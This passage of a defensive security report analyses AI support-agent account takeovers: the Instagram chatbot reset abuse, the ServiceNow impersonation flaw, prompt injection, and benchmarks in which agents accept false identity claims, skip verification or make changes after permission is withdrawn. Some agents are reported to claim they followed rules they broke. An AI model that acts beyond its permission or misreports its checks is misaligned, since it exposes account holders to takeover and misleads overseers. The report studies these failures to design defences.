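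Internal Meta documents seen by Isaac and Tan give a larger total of about 34,000 affected accounts. Attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the usernames on more than 3,500 of the breached accounts. The 20,000 figure fits the one in Maine. In the other 14,000 cases, attackers may have reset the password but failed to log in. That would match the three conditions in Meta's letter, but Meta has not confirmed it.

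### Disputed points

#### When the abuse began

Published starting dates range from March to the end of May. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) summarizes 404 Media's reporting that Telegram users had been discussing the vulnerability since March. The New York Times first wrote that hackers discovered the bug in March, and GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* preserves that wording. A later version of Isaac and Tan's Times article changes the discovery date to May, although a photo caption still gives March. Krebs on Security reports that word began to spread across several Telegram channels on 31 May.

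A discovery in May is hard to reconcile with Meta's start date of 17 April. The other dates are compatible if a small group knew the method for weeks before it became public. But Meta does not explain, in the Nebraska letter or the user notice, why its period begins on 17 April. That could be the date of the first suspicious reset it found, or the day the bug entered the code. If the bug entered the code that day, the Telegram users in March must have been discussing something else.

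By Meta's dates, the abuse lasted 44 days before the company discovered it. The 20,225 takeovers average about 450 a day, but the pace probably rose sharply once the instructions became public. Meta found the problem the same day the instructions began to circulate widely, so publicity may have alerted it before its own monitoring did.

#### Whether two-factor login protected accounts

Early reports disagreed about whether attackers could take over accounts with two-factor login. Engadget wrote that they could. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* claimed that the method bypassed two-factor authentication entirely, and Quartz made a similar claim.

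Meta writes that an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. The hackers who released the video also told their audience that the method failed against accounts with any multi-factor login. Their admission is credible because they had reason to exaggerate what they could do. Meta's total isn't further evidence, because the company counted only accounts without two-factor login.

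The contrary reports may come from confusing two kinds of code. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, writes that changing the email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication. But the code in the video was sent to the attacker's own address during recovery. It was not the second factor that Instagram asks for at login, which might come from an app or a text to the owner's phone. On present evidence, two-factor login kept the attackers out, though the owners' passwords may still have stopped working.

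#### Whether takeovers continued after the fix

According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, more users reported losing their accounts on 2 June, the day after Stone's announcement, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. TechCrunch concluded in *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) that the campaign appeared to have continued, but Meta gives 31 May as the campaign's last day.

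Some users may have lost access that week for reasons other than a new attack. Meta was locking affected accounts and sending password reset notices, and some owners may only then have discovered an earlier takeover. People trading stolen usernames on Telegram also had reason to exaggerate their successes.

Meta's internal documents still leave some doubt, because they record a decision to pause one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", and leave all other products and entry points available. If the attackers used that experiment, the decision is consistent with Meta's statement that it disabled the tool. But if another entry point led to the same faulty check, takeovers could have continued until Meta removed the check everywhere. Complaints and boasts cannot settle whether they did, but a recorded reset dated after 31 May would.

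#### Location and synthetic selfies

Attackers made their connections appear to come from near the account owner. Engadget reports that the method required this, and connects it with Meta's claim in December that its systems recognized familiar locations "better than ever". NDTV describes it only as a way to improve the chances of success, and Meta doesn't mention location in the Nebraska letter. If a matching location did reduce the evidence Meta asked for, the company was accepting a signal that attackers can choose in place of proof.

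The claim that attackers also used deepfake selfies comes from a single blog. The failure Meta describes required no face image. If the blog is right, some attackers must have defeated a separate face check, and fixing the email check would not have stopped them.

### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Most press accounts described an assistant that attackers had fooled. Experts told Reuters that AI systems with such powers remain vulnerable to prompt injection. In Krebs on Security, Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, compared AI bots to support workers whom a caller can talk into granting access.

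Meta rejects this explanation. It says that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path prevented the system from properly checking the address the claimant supplied against the one on the account. A spokesperson also told Gizmodo that internal backend checks were at fault, not the AI agent (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*).

The requests the attackers published don't look like prompt injection in the strict sense. Reuters gives the example of an attacker who tricked a Chevrolet dealership's bot into selling a car for one dollar, which no dealer would want. Meta, however, had built its assistant to arrange password resets, and the attackers asked it to do so for accounts that were not theirs. The request in the video contained a false claim but no attempt to replace the assistant's instructions.

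This supports Meta's explanation but doesn't prove it. Meta didn't include the assistant's instructions or the records of its tool calls in the Nebraska letter. If the instructions told the assistant to refuse unfamiliar addresses, the model failed as well as the code. Submitting the same request through an ordinary web form connected to the same code path would test Meta's explanation. If Meta is right, the form would also send the stranger a reset link, with no language model involved.

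Meta also had a commercial reason to clear the AI of blame. Isaac and Tan report that Meta decided after the attacks not to make major changes to its AI plans, and that it had just introduced an agent for businesses to use with their customers. The outside experts could not see the inner workings of the system they were judging.

The right fix depends on why the attacks succeeded. If attackers fooled the model, Meta could train it to be more suspicious or give it firmer instructions. But even if the improved model refused 99 percent of false requests, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

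If the backend failed to compare two addresses, Meta needs to restore the comparison in ordinary code, where the result doesn't depend on how the claimant phrases the request. This check would have stopped the takeovers under either explanation, because even a completely deceived model could not have sent a reset link to an address that wasn't on the account. Training the model would have helped only if the press explanation was correct, so Meta should restore the comparison first.

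Meta's explanation also raises a question about the intended design, because the assistant could pass on any address a claimant gave it, and only a single address comparison protected every account's password from strangers. A tool that let claimants choose only among addresses already on the account would never have received an unknown one. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". His criticism holds whether the model accepted a false claim or the backend omitted a check.

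Under both explanations, Meta's system was a confused deputy, because it used its power to reset passwords on behalf of a claimant who had no right to a reset. According to the press, this happened because the model accepted the claimant's word, while Meta said it happened because the backend never established whose address it had received.

Meta promised in the Nebraska letter to review similar recovery processes across its platforms. That review matters more if Meta's explanation is right, because the same omission could then exist in recovery pages without a chatbot.

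### The ServiceNow flaw

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle employee requests such as resetting a password or ordering a laptop. Employees can make these requests to a chatbot called Virtual Agent, and the Virtual Agent API lets them reach it from third-party chat programs such as Slack. Companies can also add Now Assist AI Agents, which use language models to carry out tasks on company records.

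Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider could use the interface to pose as any user whose email address they knew. ServiceNow fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, in October 2025, and it was disclosed in January 2026. It affected the Virtual Agent API and Now Assist AI Agents and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers who ran the software on their own servers had to install the update themselves. ServiceNow knew of no attacks that had exploited the flaw, but such an attack might look like normal activity by the impersonated user.

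Two weaknesses combined to cause the problem. An outside chat program has to prove to ServiceNow that it is an approved connection. It did this with a secret that was the same for every customer, so anyone who learned the secret from one installation could pose as an approved program at another.

ServiceNow then had to work out which of the customer's users had sent the message. It linked the sender to an account by email address alone, without asking that person to log in. This is reasonable only if the chat program is genuine and has already authenticated its user:

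genuine program + program has authenticated its user → the message comes from that user

The shared secret undermined the first condition, and when the connection was forged, nobody had met the second. An email address can identify an account, but it can't prove that the account's owner is present, because a colleague's address is usually easy to find or guess.

Fixing either weakness would have blocked this attack. If each customer had had a separate secret, an outsider could not have connected. If linking had required a login, the outsider could have sent messages, but not with any user's permissions.

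AI agents made the consequences much worse. An impostor who reached the older chatbot could use only the conversations the customer had designed, such as one for reporting a broken printer. An agent can take a more open-ended request and decide which records to create or change. If the impostor posed as an administrator, the agent could act with an administrator's permissions. In Costello's demonstration, an agent created a new account with full administrative rights. An attacker could keep using such an account after the company had fixed the original flaw, much as a thief can keep using a passkey that a service wrongly bound to Ines's account.

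In the ServiceNow case, the surrounding system had already identified the request as an administrator's, so nobody had to persuade the model. Even a more cautious model would have had little evidence that this was false. An authorization gate, the ordinary code that refuses actions without the required checks, would also have approved the request if it relied on the same false record of who was logged in. ServiceNow's permission checks could therefore work perfectly and still apply to the wrong person. On Instagram, by contrast, the system failed to check an address when it acted, by Meta's account.

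According to AppOmni, ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the powerful agent that Costello had used in the demonstration. Replacing the credentials stops an impostor from getting in with the old ones, and removing the agent limits what an impostor could do after getting in another way.

| | Instagram | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|
| What the system took as proof | Control of an email address that the claimant had supplied | A secret common to all customers, together with a user's email address |
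| Which check was absent | Whether that address already belonged to the account | Whether the sender could log in as that user |
| What the agent could then do | Arrange a password reset | Create or change records with the user's permissions, including new administrator accounts |
| What limited the damage | Two-factor login, and the tool's shutdown on 31 May | A fix before disclosure, with no known exploitation |

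Two-factor login would have protected users in only one of these cases. The Instagram attackers obtained a new password but still had to use the ordinary login, where a second factor stopped them. An attacker on ServiceNow would have bypassed the login because linking by email address replaced it, so requiring a security key from every employee would have protected a company no better than requiring only passwords.

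## Why conversation cannot establish identity

It is unclear whether the Instagram attackers fooled Meta's assistant or only benefited from a missing check behind it. But claimants can fool a support agent, partly because of the form in which it receives their words.

### What the model receives

When Ines opens a chat with her pension service, software assembles one text for the language model. It begins with the operator's rules, such as an instruction to make no changes before verification, followed by Ines's messages, the results of any tool calls, and the text of any document she uploads. The model reads all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its reply by repeatedly predicting the next token.

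A tool call might return the line "recovery email confirmed in 2024", and a claimant can type the same line. The account system can tell the two apart because the tool's line came from a database that the claimant cannot write to, but the model receives both as text. Developers put markers around each part of the input to show its origin, and they train models to give the operator's rules more weight. This makes a model less likely to treat "I am the owner" as a fact from the account system, but the tendency is learned and can fail.

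Even a model that always knew which participant had written each line could not rely on the statement "I am the owner", because an impostor would write it too. Like the signals behind a risk score, words are evidence only if owners and impostors differ in how likely they are to say them. In the earlier example of a million recovery requests, 0.5 percent came from attackers. If owners and attackers are equally likely to tell a plausible story about a lost phone, attackers still make up 0.5 percent of the claimants who tell one. Personal details help only to the extent that impostors don't know them, and secret questions have the same weakness.

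A recovery code is much better evidence, even when typed into the same chat, because the service can check it against its own records.

### A test that the model sets and marks itself

Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, studied what happens when a model has no such record and the user asks it to verify a claim anyway. They told each of five models that they had helped develop it, and all five rejected the bare claim. They then asked each model for ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user. If the model set a test, they supplied detailed answers and asked for a verdict. They had prepared the answers outside the model, from public documentation and general engineering knowledge, and never supplied a credential.

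| Model | Response to the request for a test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused, because it could not check the answers | Could not verify the claimant |
| ChatGPT | Tested knowledge, and explained that knowledge does not prove identity | Could not verify the claimant |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Set and marked a technical test | Declared the claimant verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Set and marked a technical test | Declared the claimant verified |
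| Llama 3.2 | Set and marked a technical test | Accepted the claimant as its developer |

Qwen welcomed the claimant back to the team and offered to help with the codebase. Mistral had asked about an undisclosed dataset and private evaluation measures, but it had no record of the right answers, so it could judge only whether the replies sounded like something a developer would know. A service that uses secret questions at least has the owner's original answers to compare. Harder questions would not have helped Mistral, because it wrote the questions, decided what a good answer would look like and graded the replies without using any information from outside the conversation.

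The false verdicts didn't give the user any new access. When Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether verified status changed what the user could see or do, both answered no. Llama claimed to see its own settings and infrastructure, but some of these claims didn't match the Windows computer it was running on. It still refused to reveal server names, keys and other secrets.

This was a small study with one basic protocol. Abbas and Xu don't report how many times they ran each conversation or which versions of ChatGPT and Claude they used, so their results show that these failures can happen but not how often. They also observed no tool calls. The statements from Qwen and Mistral that their permissions had not changed were untested descriptions of their own behaviour.

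A false verdict becomes dangerous when other software relies on it. Suppose a support agent ends a chat with Ines's impostor by writing "customer verified" in the case notes. The next day, another agent treats the notes as company records and resets the password. Abbas and Xu warn that this could happen, though they did not observe it. They propose a rule that text written by a user or a model can never create or change an authenticated identity.

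### Three failures and their remedies

An agent can also mishandle identity without accepting a false claim. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines separate violations for customer-service agents that skip required identity checks and for agents that bend the rules because a customer manipulates them, for example by falsely claiming authority. Prompt injection needs its own category because the agent follows an outsider's instructions.

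| Failure | How it could affect Ines's account | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Believing a false claim | A thief says that a colleague has already verified him, and the agent accepts it | Look up the fact in a record that the claimant cannot write to |
| Skipping a required step | The agent knows it must obtain a recovery code, but changes the address without one after a long conversation | Make ordinary code refuse the change until the step is complete |
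| Obeying injected instructions | The agent reads an uploaded letter that contains an order to change the address, and complies | Limit what the agent can do while it handles text from outsiders |

Fixing one failure may leave the others in place. For example, an agent trained to be suspicious of callers can still miss a verification step, and ensuring that it completes every step does not prevent it from recording a false answer.

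### How well service agents follow identity rules

Several research groups have measured these failures by testing agents in simulated companies, usually with a second model playing the customer. For *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) made 3,300 telephone calls to 11 AI voice agents at a fictional bank. The agents had written instructions to obtain a card's last four digits, the caller's name, and an address or phone number before revealing or changing anything. The researchers work for Veris AI, which runs the simulation platform they used.

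The agents were good at resisting direct attempts to avoid verification. Each scenario had 33 calls. The agents handled all 33 correctly when the caller tried to get past verification with a story about a branch manager, 32 when the caller applied pressure as a bank employee, and 29 when the caller claimed to have passed verification earlier.

The agents were much worse at withholding information about the check itself. When callers tried to find out which detail they had got wrong, the agents handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly. An agent could refuse to touch the account and still help the caller pass the next time by revealing which detail was wrong. Suppose an impostor has 20 plausible values for each of two details. Finding the right pair could take 400 attempts if the service reports only that the check failed, but at most 20 if it identifies the wrong details after each attempt.

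Pressure also made the agents skip steps. The bank's rules required them to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without a freeze, the agents followed the rule on only one call in 33. Freezing a card is not an identity check, but the result suggests that an agent that reliably refuses obvious impostors may still skip a routine step when the customer objects to it.

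In a second test, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, moved part of the rule into code. The agents worked for a fictional electricity company, and their tools blocked access to customer records until verification succeeded. The agents respected the restriction on 99.0 percent of graded calls but made the correct account changes on only 54.8 percent. The first figure somewhat overstates their performance, because an agent that never verified the caller also passed if it disclosed nothing and left the account alone. The two tests used different companies and tasks, so they can't show how much the code helped, but they do show that blocking access to an account and serving its owner well are separate problems.

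The verification tool in the second test also did not report which detail was wrong. The agents could still guess aloud, but they had no correct answer to leak.

#### Callers who are trying to commit fraud

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four models on 107 attacks against a fictional bank, and the models handled between 49.5 and 64.5 percent of them safely. On nine attempts at account takeover, the models handled between three and eight safely. The model that did worst on those nine had the second-best score overall, so an overall score can hide a weakness that matters for account recovery.

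An agent could keep the thief out and still be graded unsafe if it missed the warning sign or passed the case to a person without giving the correct reason. A language model graded the transcripts without a separate check of the tool calls, and each attack ran only once. The test also included no honest customers, so it didn't penalize models that would turn them away.

The models did worst overall on attempts to move criminal money through accounts, but they also struggled with attacks that depended on earlier events. The best model handled nine of these 17 attacks safely. In one of Pai and Xian's examples, a caller gives a recovery code that is nearly right and then immediately gives the exact one. The second code looks valid by itself, so the agent has to connect it with the first to see that the caller may be guessing. In these tests, the researchers supplied the relevant bank policy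 whenever the models searched for it. When the best model had to find the policy itself among 698 documents, its score fell from 64.5 to 51.0 percent.

#### Checks that agents skip or ignore

An agent can reach the right result without verifying the claimant. If it resets the password for someone who happens to be the account owner, the final database looks correct. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark later renamed SOPBench, was designed to catch this. It states each rule in plain language for the agent and in code for grading. The grading code records any action whose conditions were not met, compares the final databases, and checks that the agent carried out every required verification first.

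Of the seven models tested in all five fields, GPT-4o did best, passing 69 percent of 663 tasks. The other six passed between 31 and 49 percent. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, passed 92 percent of the healthcare tasks. User persuasion reduced performance further, to as low as 25 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in healthcare. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are a starting point.

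Recent models still have trouble following long sets of rules. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2 percent of trials. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the top configurations' scores, so many failures were near misses, but in account recovery the one missed requirement could be the identity check.

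Panavas and colleagues found that some agents carried out a required check and then acted against its result, and that some reported following rules they had broken. An agent's statement that it verified Ines is therefore poor evidence that it did. The customer may not notice the agent's failure either. In the electricity company test, the simulated callers believed they had got what they wanted on 2,072 calls, but Meyer and colleagues found that the agent had failed on 54 percent of them.

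### Reliability over repeated conversations

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent will do the same thing tomorrow. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer-service agents, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of *k* separate trials. If every trial has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

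pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An agent that succeeds in 95 percent of conversations has about a 66 percent chance of succeeding in eight in a row (0.95⁸). Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of their tasks, and that its pass^8 on retail tasks, the rate at which it completed the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25 percent.

Real agents are more likely to succeed on some tasks than others. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 banking tasks whose rules were spread over about 700 documents. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 succeeded 24.7 percent of the time on a single trial and 13.4 percent of the time on four in a row. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded four times in a row only about 0.4 percent of the time (0.247⁴). The actual rate was much higher because the model solved some tasks dependably and failed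 others almost every time.

That pattern helps attackers. An agent that withstands 95 percent of attacks on average may always withstand 19 kinds of attack and always fall for a twentieth, so an attacker who finds the twentieth can succeed reliably.

Results on other tasks vary from one trial to the next. In the electricity company test, the typical system passed 45 of the 100 tasks at least once and failed them at least once in three attempts, partly because the researchers changed the background noise. A single good demonstration of a support agent is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat the next caller.

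Most failures in Shi and colleagues' test did not involve deception, but about 4 percent came from agents trusting the user too much. In one task, the bank's system showed that a disputed payment was still under review. When the user claimed that the bank had approved it, many agents went ahead without checking. The models tested date from around the end of 2025, and current ones may well score higher.

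### Why prompt injection persists

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's surname directly into a command, a malicious visitor can enter text that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers prevent this by using a parameterised query, which sends the command and the surname separately so that the database treats the surname as data, whatever it contains.

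David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure exists. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text before it, with no separate channel for data, so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

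The hostile text can come from a document as well as from the person in the chat. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to judge a CV that contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate. A support agent that reads uploaded letters or the text on identity documents faces the same risk. The service can't simply refuse to read such documents, because they are part of the evidence in account recovery.

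Developers can make injection harder by training models to favour the operator's instructions, marking outside text as data, and looking for suspicious content. David C considers these measures useful but warns against products that claim to stop the attack. A filter that blocks known phrases fails because attackers can always reword the instruction. Researchers who adapted their attacks to published defences got past most of the defences they tested.

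David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by adding the missing check, as Meta promised to do for Instagram, but a language model still carries some risk after every repair. David C advises designers to consider the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent can reset any customer's password, the attacker could take over any customer's account. David C also advises designers to reconsider using a language model if the service can't tolerate the remaining risk.

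### Better models and tired workers

Defenders of AI support agents can reply that models are improving quickly and that the alternative is a human help-desk worker, who may give in to a caller who cries or shouts at the end of a shift. Some sites in Amft and colleagues' study waived their own recovery rules. A model doesn't tire, and a company can correct every copy of it at once.

A good current model plausibly resists a crude impostor better than many people would. All five models in Abbas and Xu's study rejected the bare claim, and the voice agents refused nearly every caller who claimed special authority. Eight of the 11 agents in Meyer and colleagues' study did better on calls with adversarial pressure than on ordinary ones. However, none of these studies tested human workers on the same calls, so they can't settle the comparison.

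Refusing more often is also different from telling owners and impostors apart. An agent that refused every claimant without a code would stop every impostor who relied on a story, but it would also refuse every owner without a code. That may be the right policy, but software can enforce it with a one-line check. The model's judgement would add something only if it could distinguish owners from impostors who present the same evidence. When both say the same things, neither a better model nor a more rested worker can tell them apart.

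Attackers can also try again. The table assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of fooling the agent.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the agent withstands eight attempts | Attempts needed for at least an even chance of success | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 14 | 500 |
| 1% | 92% | 69 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 693 | 10 |
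| 0.01% | 99.92% | 6,932 | 1 |

An agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts would probably show no failures in a benchmark of 100 calls. An attacker who can automate conversations about thousands of accounts would still get into some of them. Attackers can also call a human help desk repeatedly, but each call takes up a worker's time, and a story that works on one worker may fail on the next. If the same model answers every chat, wording that works once is likely to work on other accounts.

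A service can limit attempts in a conversation, as it does with recovery codes, but they are hard to count because there is no clear failure like a wrong code. A claimant who changes his story, adds a detail or repeats a question more politely may have made one attempt or several. The account's real owner behaves in much the same way when she is struggling to explain what happened to her phone.

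## Keeping authority outside the model

A service can make it useless for an attacker to persuade a support agent, even though it can't reliably count or judge the attempts. In the design described here, the model talks with the claimant and proposes changes, separate services check the evidence, and ordinary code decides whether the evidence is enough. A claimant who completely deceives the model still lacks the proof the code requires.

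### One request, step by step

Ines has lost her phone, but she remembers her password and can read her email on a tablet. On her replacement phone, she opens the pension service's help page and enters her account name. The service opens a recovery case for that account, though so far it has only her claim to be Ines.

The phone creates a new passkey and sends the public key to the service, which stores it without attaching it to the account. The support agent works out from the chat what Ines needs and proposes a typed request, a message with fixed fields that accept only certain values. This request's fields are the action ("bind passkey"), the identifier of the stored passkey and the case number. It has no field for Ines's story or for the agent's opinion of it.

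The request goes to the authorization gate, which checks the verification state. This record, kept outside the model, lists the checks the claimant has passed, the account they apply to, and when they expire. The gate finds no passed checks, so it refuses the request and reports that the action requires the password and one recovery code.

Ines enters her password on a separate page, not in the chat. The login service checks it and writes a proof to the verification state. The code service emails a code to the address on file, with a message saying that the code will add a new passkey. When she enters the code on the same page, the code service writes another proof. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a similar arrangement for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. There, a trusted web page collects the credentials, so they never pass through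 the agent's software.

The agent then repeats its request. The gate finds both proofs and forwards the request to the account system, which checks everything again, binds the new passkey, cancels the lost one and notifies Ines.

```
gate(request, case):
    rule = RULES[request.action]
    if no rule exists: refuse
    if request.new_value is not a kind the rule allows: refuse
    needed = strictest of (rule.minimum, risk engine's demand,
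                           model's demand)
    proofs = unused, unexpired proofs that name case.account,
             request.action and request.new_value
    if proofs do not meet needed: refuse and list what is missing
    send request, case and proofs to the account system

account_system(request, case, proofs):
    in one indivisible step:
        repeat the gate's checks against current records
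        if any check fails: refuse
        mark the proofs as used and make the change
    notify the account holder
```

The gate may reveal which kinds of proof are missing, but never which answer was wrong.

### The rules and their reasons

The gate refuses any action that has no rule. Developers keep adding functions to agents, and sooner or later someone will forget to write a rule for one. Ines may then find that a new feature doesn't work, but nobody can use it to take over her account. Updates to outside tools can also add functions that have no rule. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that an update may let a read-only connection change data, and recommends blocking new functions until someone has reviewed them.

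The model must have no function that writes to the verification state. In the bank that Shi and colleagues simulated, the agent looks up the customer's record, judges whether the customer has correctly given two of four details, such as a date of birth and a phone number, and then calls a function that logs the customer as verified. If a caller misleads the model, the log will contain a verification that never took place. Meyer and colleagues, who simulated an electricity company, moved the comparison into a tool that reports whether the details match and locks after three failures, so the model can start the check but can't decide its result.

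Each proof names one account, one action and one new value. It works once and expires within minutes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories about three AI agent products, mostly used for programming. In 12 of them, the agent did something the user's approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments hidden from the user. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts had changed, for example after someone had rewritten an approved script. Thirteen advisories concern a single product, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is.

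The model may ask for stronger proof but can't accept weaker proof. It may notice something that the code misses, such as a claimant who seems to be repeating another person's instructions, and ask for an extra check. A second model can help in the same way. *The Verifier Tax*, a 2026 study of tool-using agents, instructs a reviewing model to approve searches but reject database changes until the customer has confirmed their identity. But an attacker may deceive the reviewer too, so its approval must not replace proof.

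Reading account data and changing the account need separate permissions. The agent doesn't need Ines's pension statements to explain how recovery works, and it still has no reason to open them after she provides the proof needed to bind a passkey. The service can reverse some mistaken changes, but it can't take back information the agent has disclosed.

Finally, the account system must enforce the rules itself, where the data are stored. The agent, the website, the phone app and the help desk's software may all change the same record, and a check placed in front of the agent covers only one of these routes. According to Meta, the Instagram bug was in a code path separate from the assistant. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

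### An Instagram-style request at the gate

Suppose an attacker names Ines's account, appears to be in her home city and tells a story that the model fully accepts. Every request in the table then reaches the gate with a favorable assessment from the model, except the last, which bypasses the gate.

| What the attacker tries | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Link a new email address | Add recovery address | The gate refuses, because the rule requires a level 2 login and the verification state contains none |
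| Receive a code at the new address | Send recovery code | The gate refuses, because the address field accepts only a label such as "email 1" for an address on file |
| Receive a code at the old address | Send recovery code to "email 1" | The gate allows it, and the code goes to Ines |
| Guess the code | None; the attacker uses the code page | The code service rejects the guess and counts it |
| Claim that a colleague has already verified him | Bind passkey | The gate refuses, because it finds no proofs |
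| Use an old recovery page that bypasses the gate | Reset password | The account system refuses, because it finds no proofs |

The attack on Instagram would have stopped at the first or second row. The familiar location may lower the attacker's risk score, but a low score can't reduce the minimum evidence required for an action. The gate still lets the attacker send Ines unwanted codes, so the service has to limit how often anyone can request one.

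### What each rule prevents

The next table removes one rule at a time from both the gate and the account system and leaves the others in place.

| Rule removed | What gets through |
|---|---|
| Deny by default | A new function for changing phone numbers, for which nobody wrote a rule, runs without any check |
| Codes go only to addresses on file | The attacker earns a valid proof by reading his own mailbox, as on Instagram |
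| The model can't write verification state | The agent records a convincing story as a completed check |
| A proof names one account | The attacker passes the checks for his own account and uses the proofs on Ines's |
| A proof names one action | An injected instruction uses the code that Ines entered to view a statement to redirect her pension |
| A proof names one new value | An injected instruction replaces the bank account number that Ines approved with another |
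| A proof expires | Someone finds Ines's case open on a library computer the next day and completes the change |
| The model can't accept weaker proof | A thief who controls only Ines's email persuades the agent to waive the password |
| Reading needs its own permission | The agent reveals Ines's email address, and the attacker tries to break into that mailbox |
| The account system repeats the checks | The old recovery page resets the password without consulting the gate |

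Letting the model write verification state does the most damage, because the gate and the account system both rely on that record. If the record is false, checking it again gives the same wrong result. Letting the agent read too much doesn't give an attacker the account directly, but it can help them obtain evidence that the gate will accept.

### The agent's own permissions

The support agent also needs credentials to call the gate, and these should allow as little as possible. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials limited to the task. It also suggests identifying the "maximum completed effect", the most serious result an agent can produce before another independent decision. For the agent in the trace, that effect is sending a code to an address on file.

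An agent acting for a user often appears in the records as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends replacing this impersonation with delegation, in which the agent presents a token that names both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. If Ines is logged in and asks the agent to change her postal address, the record then shows who authorized the change and which agent made it.

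A locked-out claimant can't delegate in this way, because the service hasn't established that the claimant has any authority over the account. The agent instead acts for the service, which has much more power over accounts than any customer does. The agent's credentials should therefore cover only the open case and the few actions that recovery needs. They shouldn't expand to Ines's full permissions when the claimant passes a check, because even an approved recovery allows only binding a new authenticator.

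Agents may also pass work to other agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls for each agent to narrow the permissions it passes on, so an agent that translates Ines's messages should not receive permission to request codes. Some token formats let an agent create a narrower token without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but it makes revocation harder because the issuer may not know which tokens exist. The paper suggests limiting how many times a token works. If a token allows only one change, at most one change can be made with it before it is revoked.

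### Permission at the moment of change

A gate can approve a request correctly and still cause harm if the facts change before the account system acts. Ines might report her email account stolen a second after the gate has accepted a code sent to it. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which requires a complete and current justification when a change becomes permanent. A justification has five parts, shown here with examples from Ines's recovery.

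| Part | What the account system checks |
|---|---|
| Grant | The proofs are still valid and cover this change |
| Premises | The address that received the code is still on the account |
| Dependencies | Any required waiting period has ended |
| Binding | The passkey about to be added is the one that the proofs name |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or disputed the case |

In simplified form, a change may go ahead only if

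there is a justification *J* such that grant(*J*) and premises(*J*) and dependencies(*J*) and binding(*J*) and eligibility(*J*) all hold

All five parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose Ines approves a change of phone number when her account record is at version 7. The record moves to version 8, and she approves the change again but then withdraws that second approval. Neither approval is now valid, since the first is for an old version and the second has been withdrawn. But a gate that checks separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval was for the current version would allow the change, because the first approval passes one check and the second passes the other.

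The account system performs the check and the action in one indivisible step so that nothing can change between them. If a separate system holds the approvals, it can issue a reservation that names the exact change, works once and expires quickly. Ines might withdraw her approval while the reservation is still valid, in which case the outdated approval can remain usable until the reservation expires.

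#### What happens when permission disappears

Santos-Grueiro tested five models on three retail tasks from τ-bench: changing an address, returning goods and cancelling an order. In one condition, the researcher withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Without protection, the agents made an unauthorized change in 13 of 15 runs, and all 13 received full marks on the benchmark. Nothing available to the agents showed that permission had been withdrawn, so even a perfect model would have needed a check by the account system. With that check in place, no unauthorized changes went through.

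In a larger test of 18 tasks, agents were instructed to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Each model had 36 unprotected runs in which permission disappeared without notice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorized change in 25 of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the agents received an explicit notice, the numbers fell to 1 and 0. Giving them a function to check the current status reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's total to 2, but Sonnet's only to 22, because Sonnet often didn't use it.

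The protected system allowed no unauthorized changes, and it refused no legitimate ones in runs where permission remained valid. In Santos-Grueiro's timing tests, the process took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and using the general-purpose gate instead of simpler code that enforced the same policy added less than a millisecond on average.

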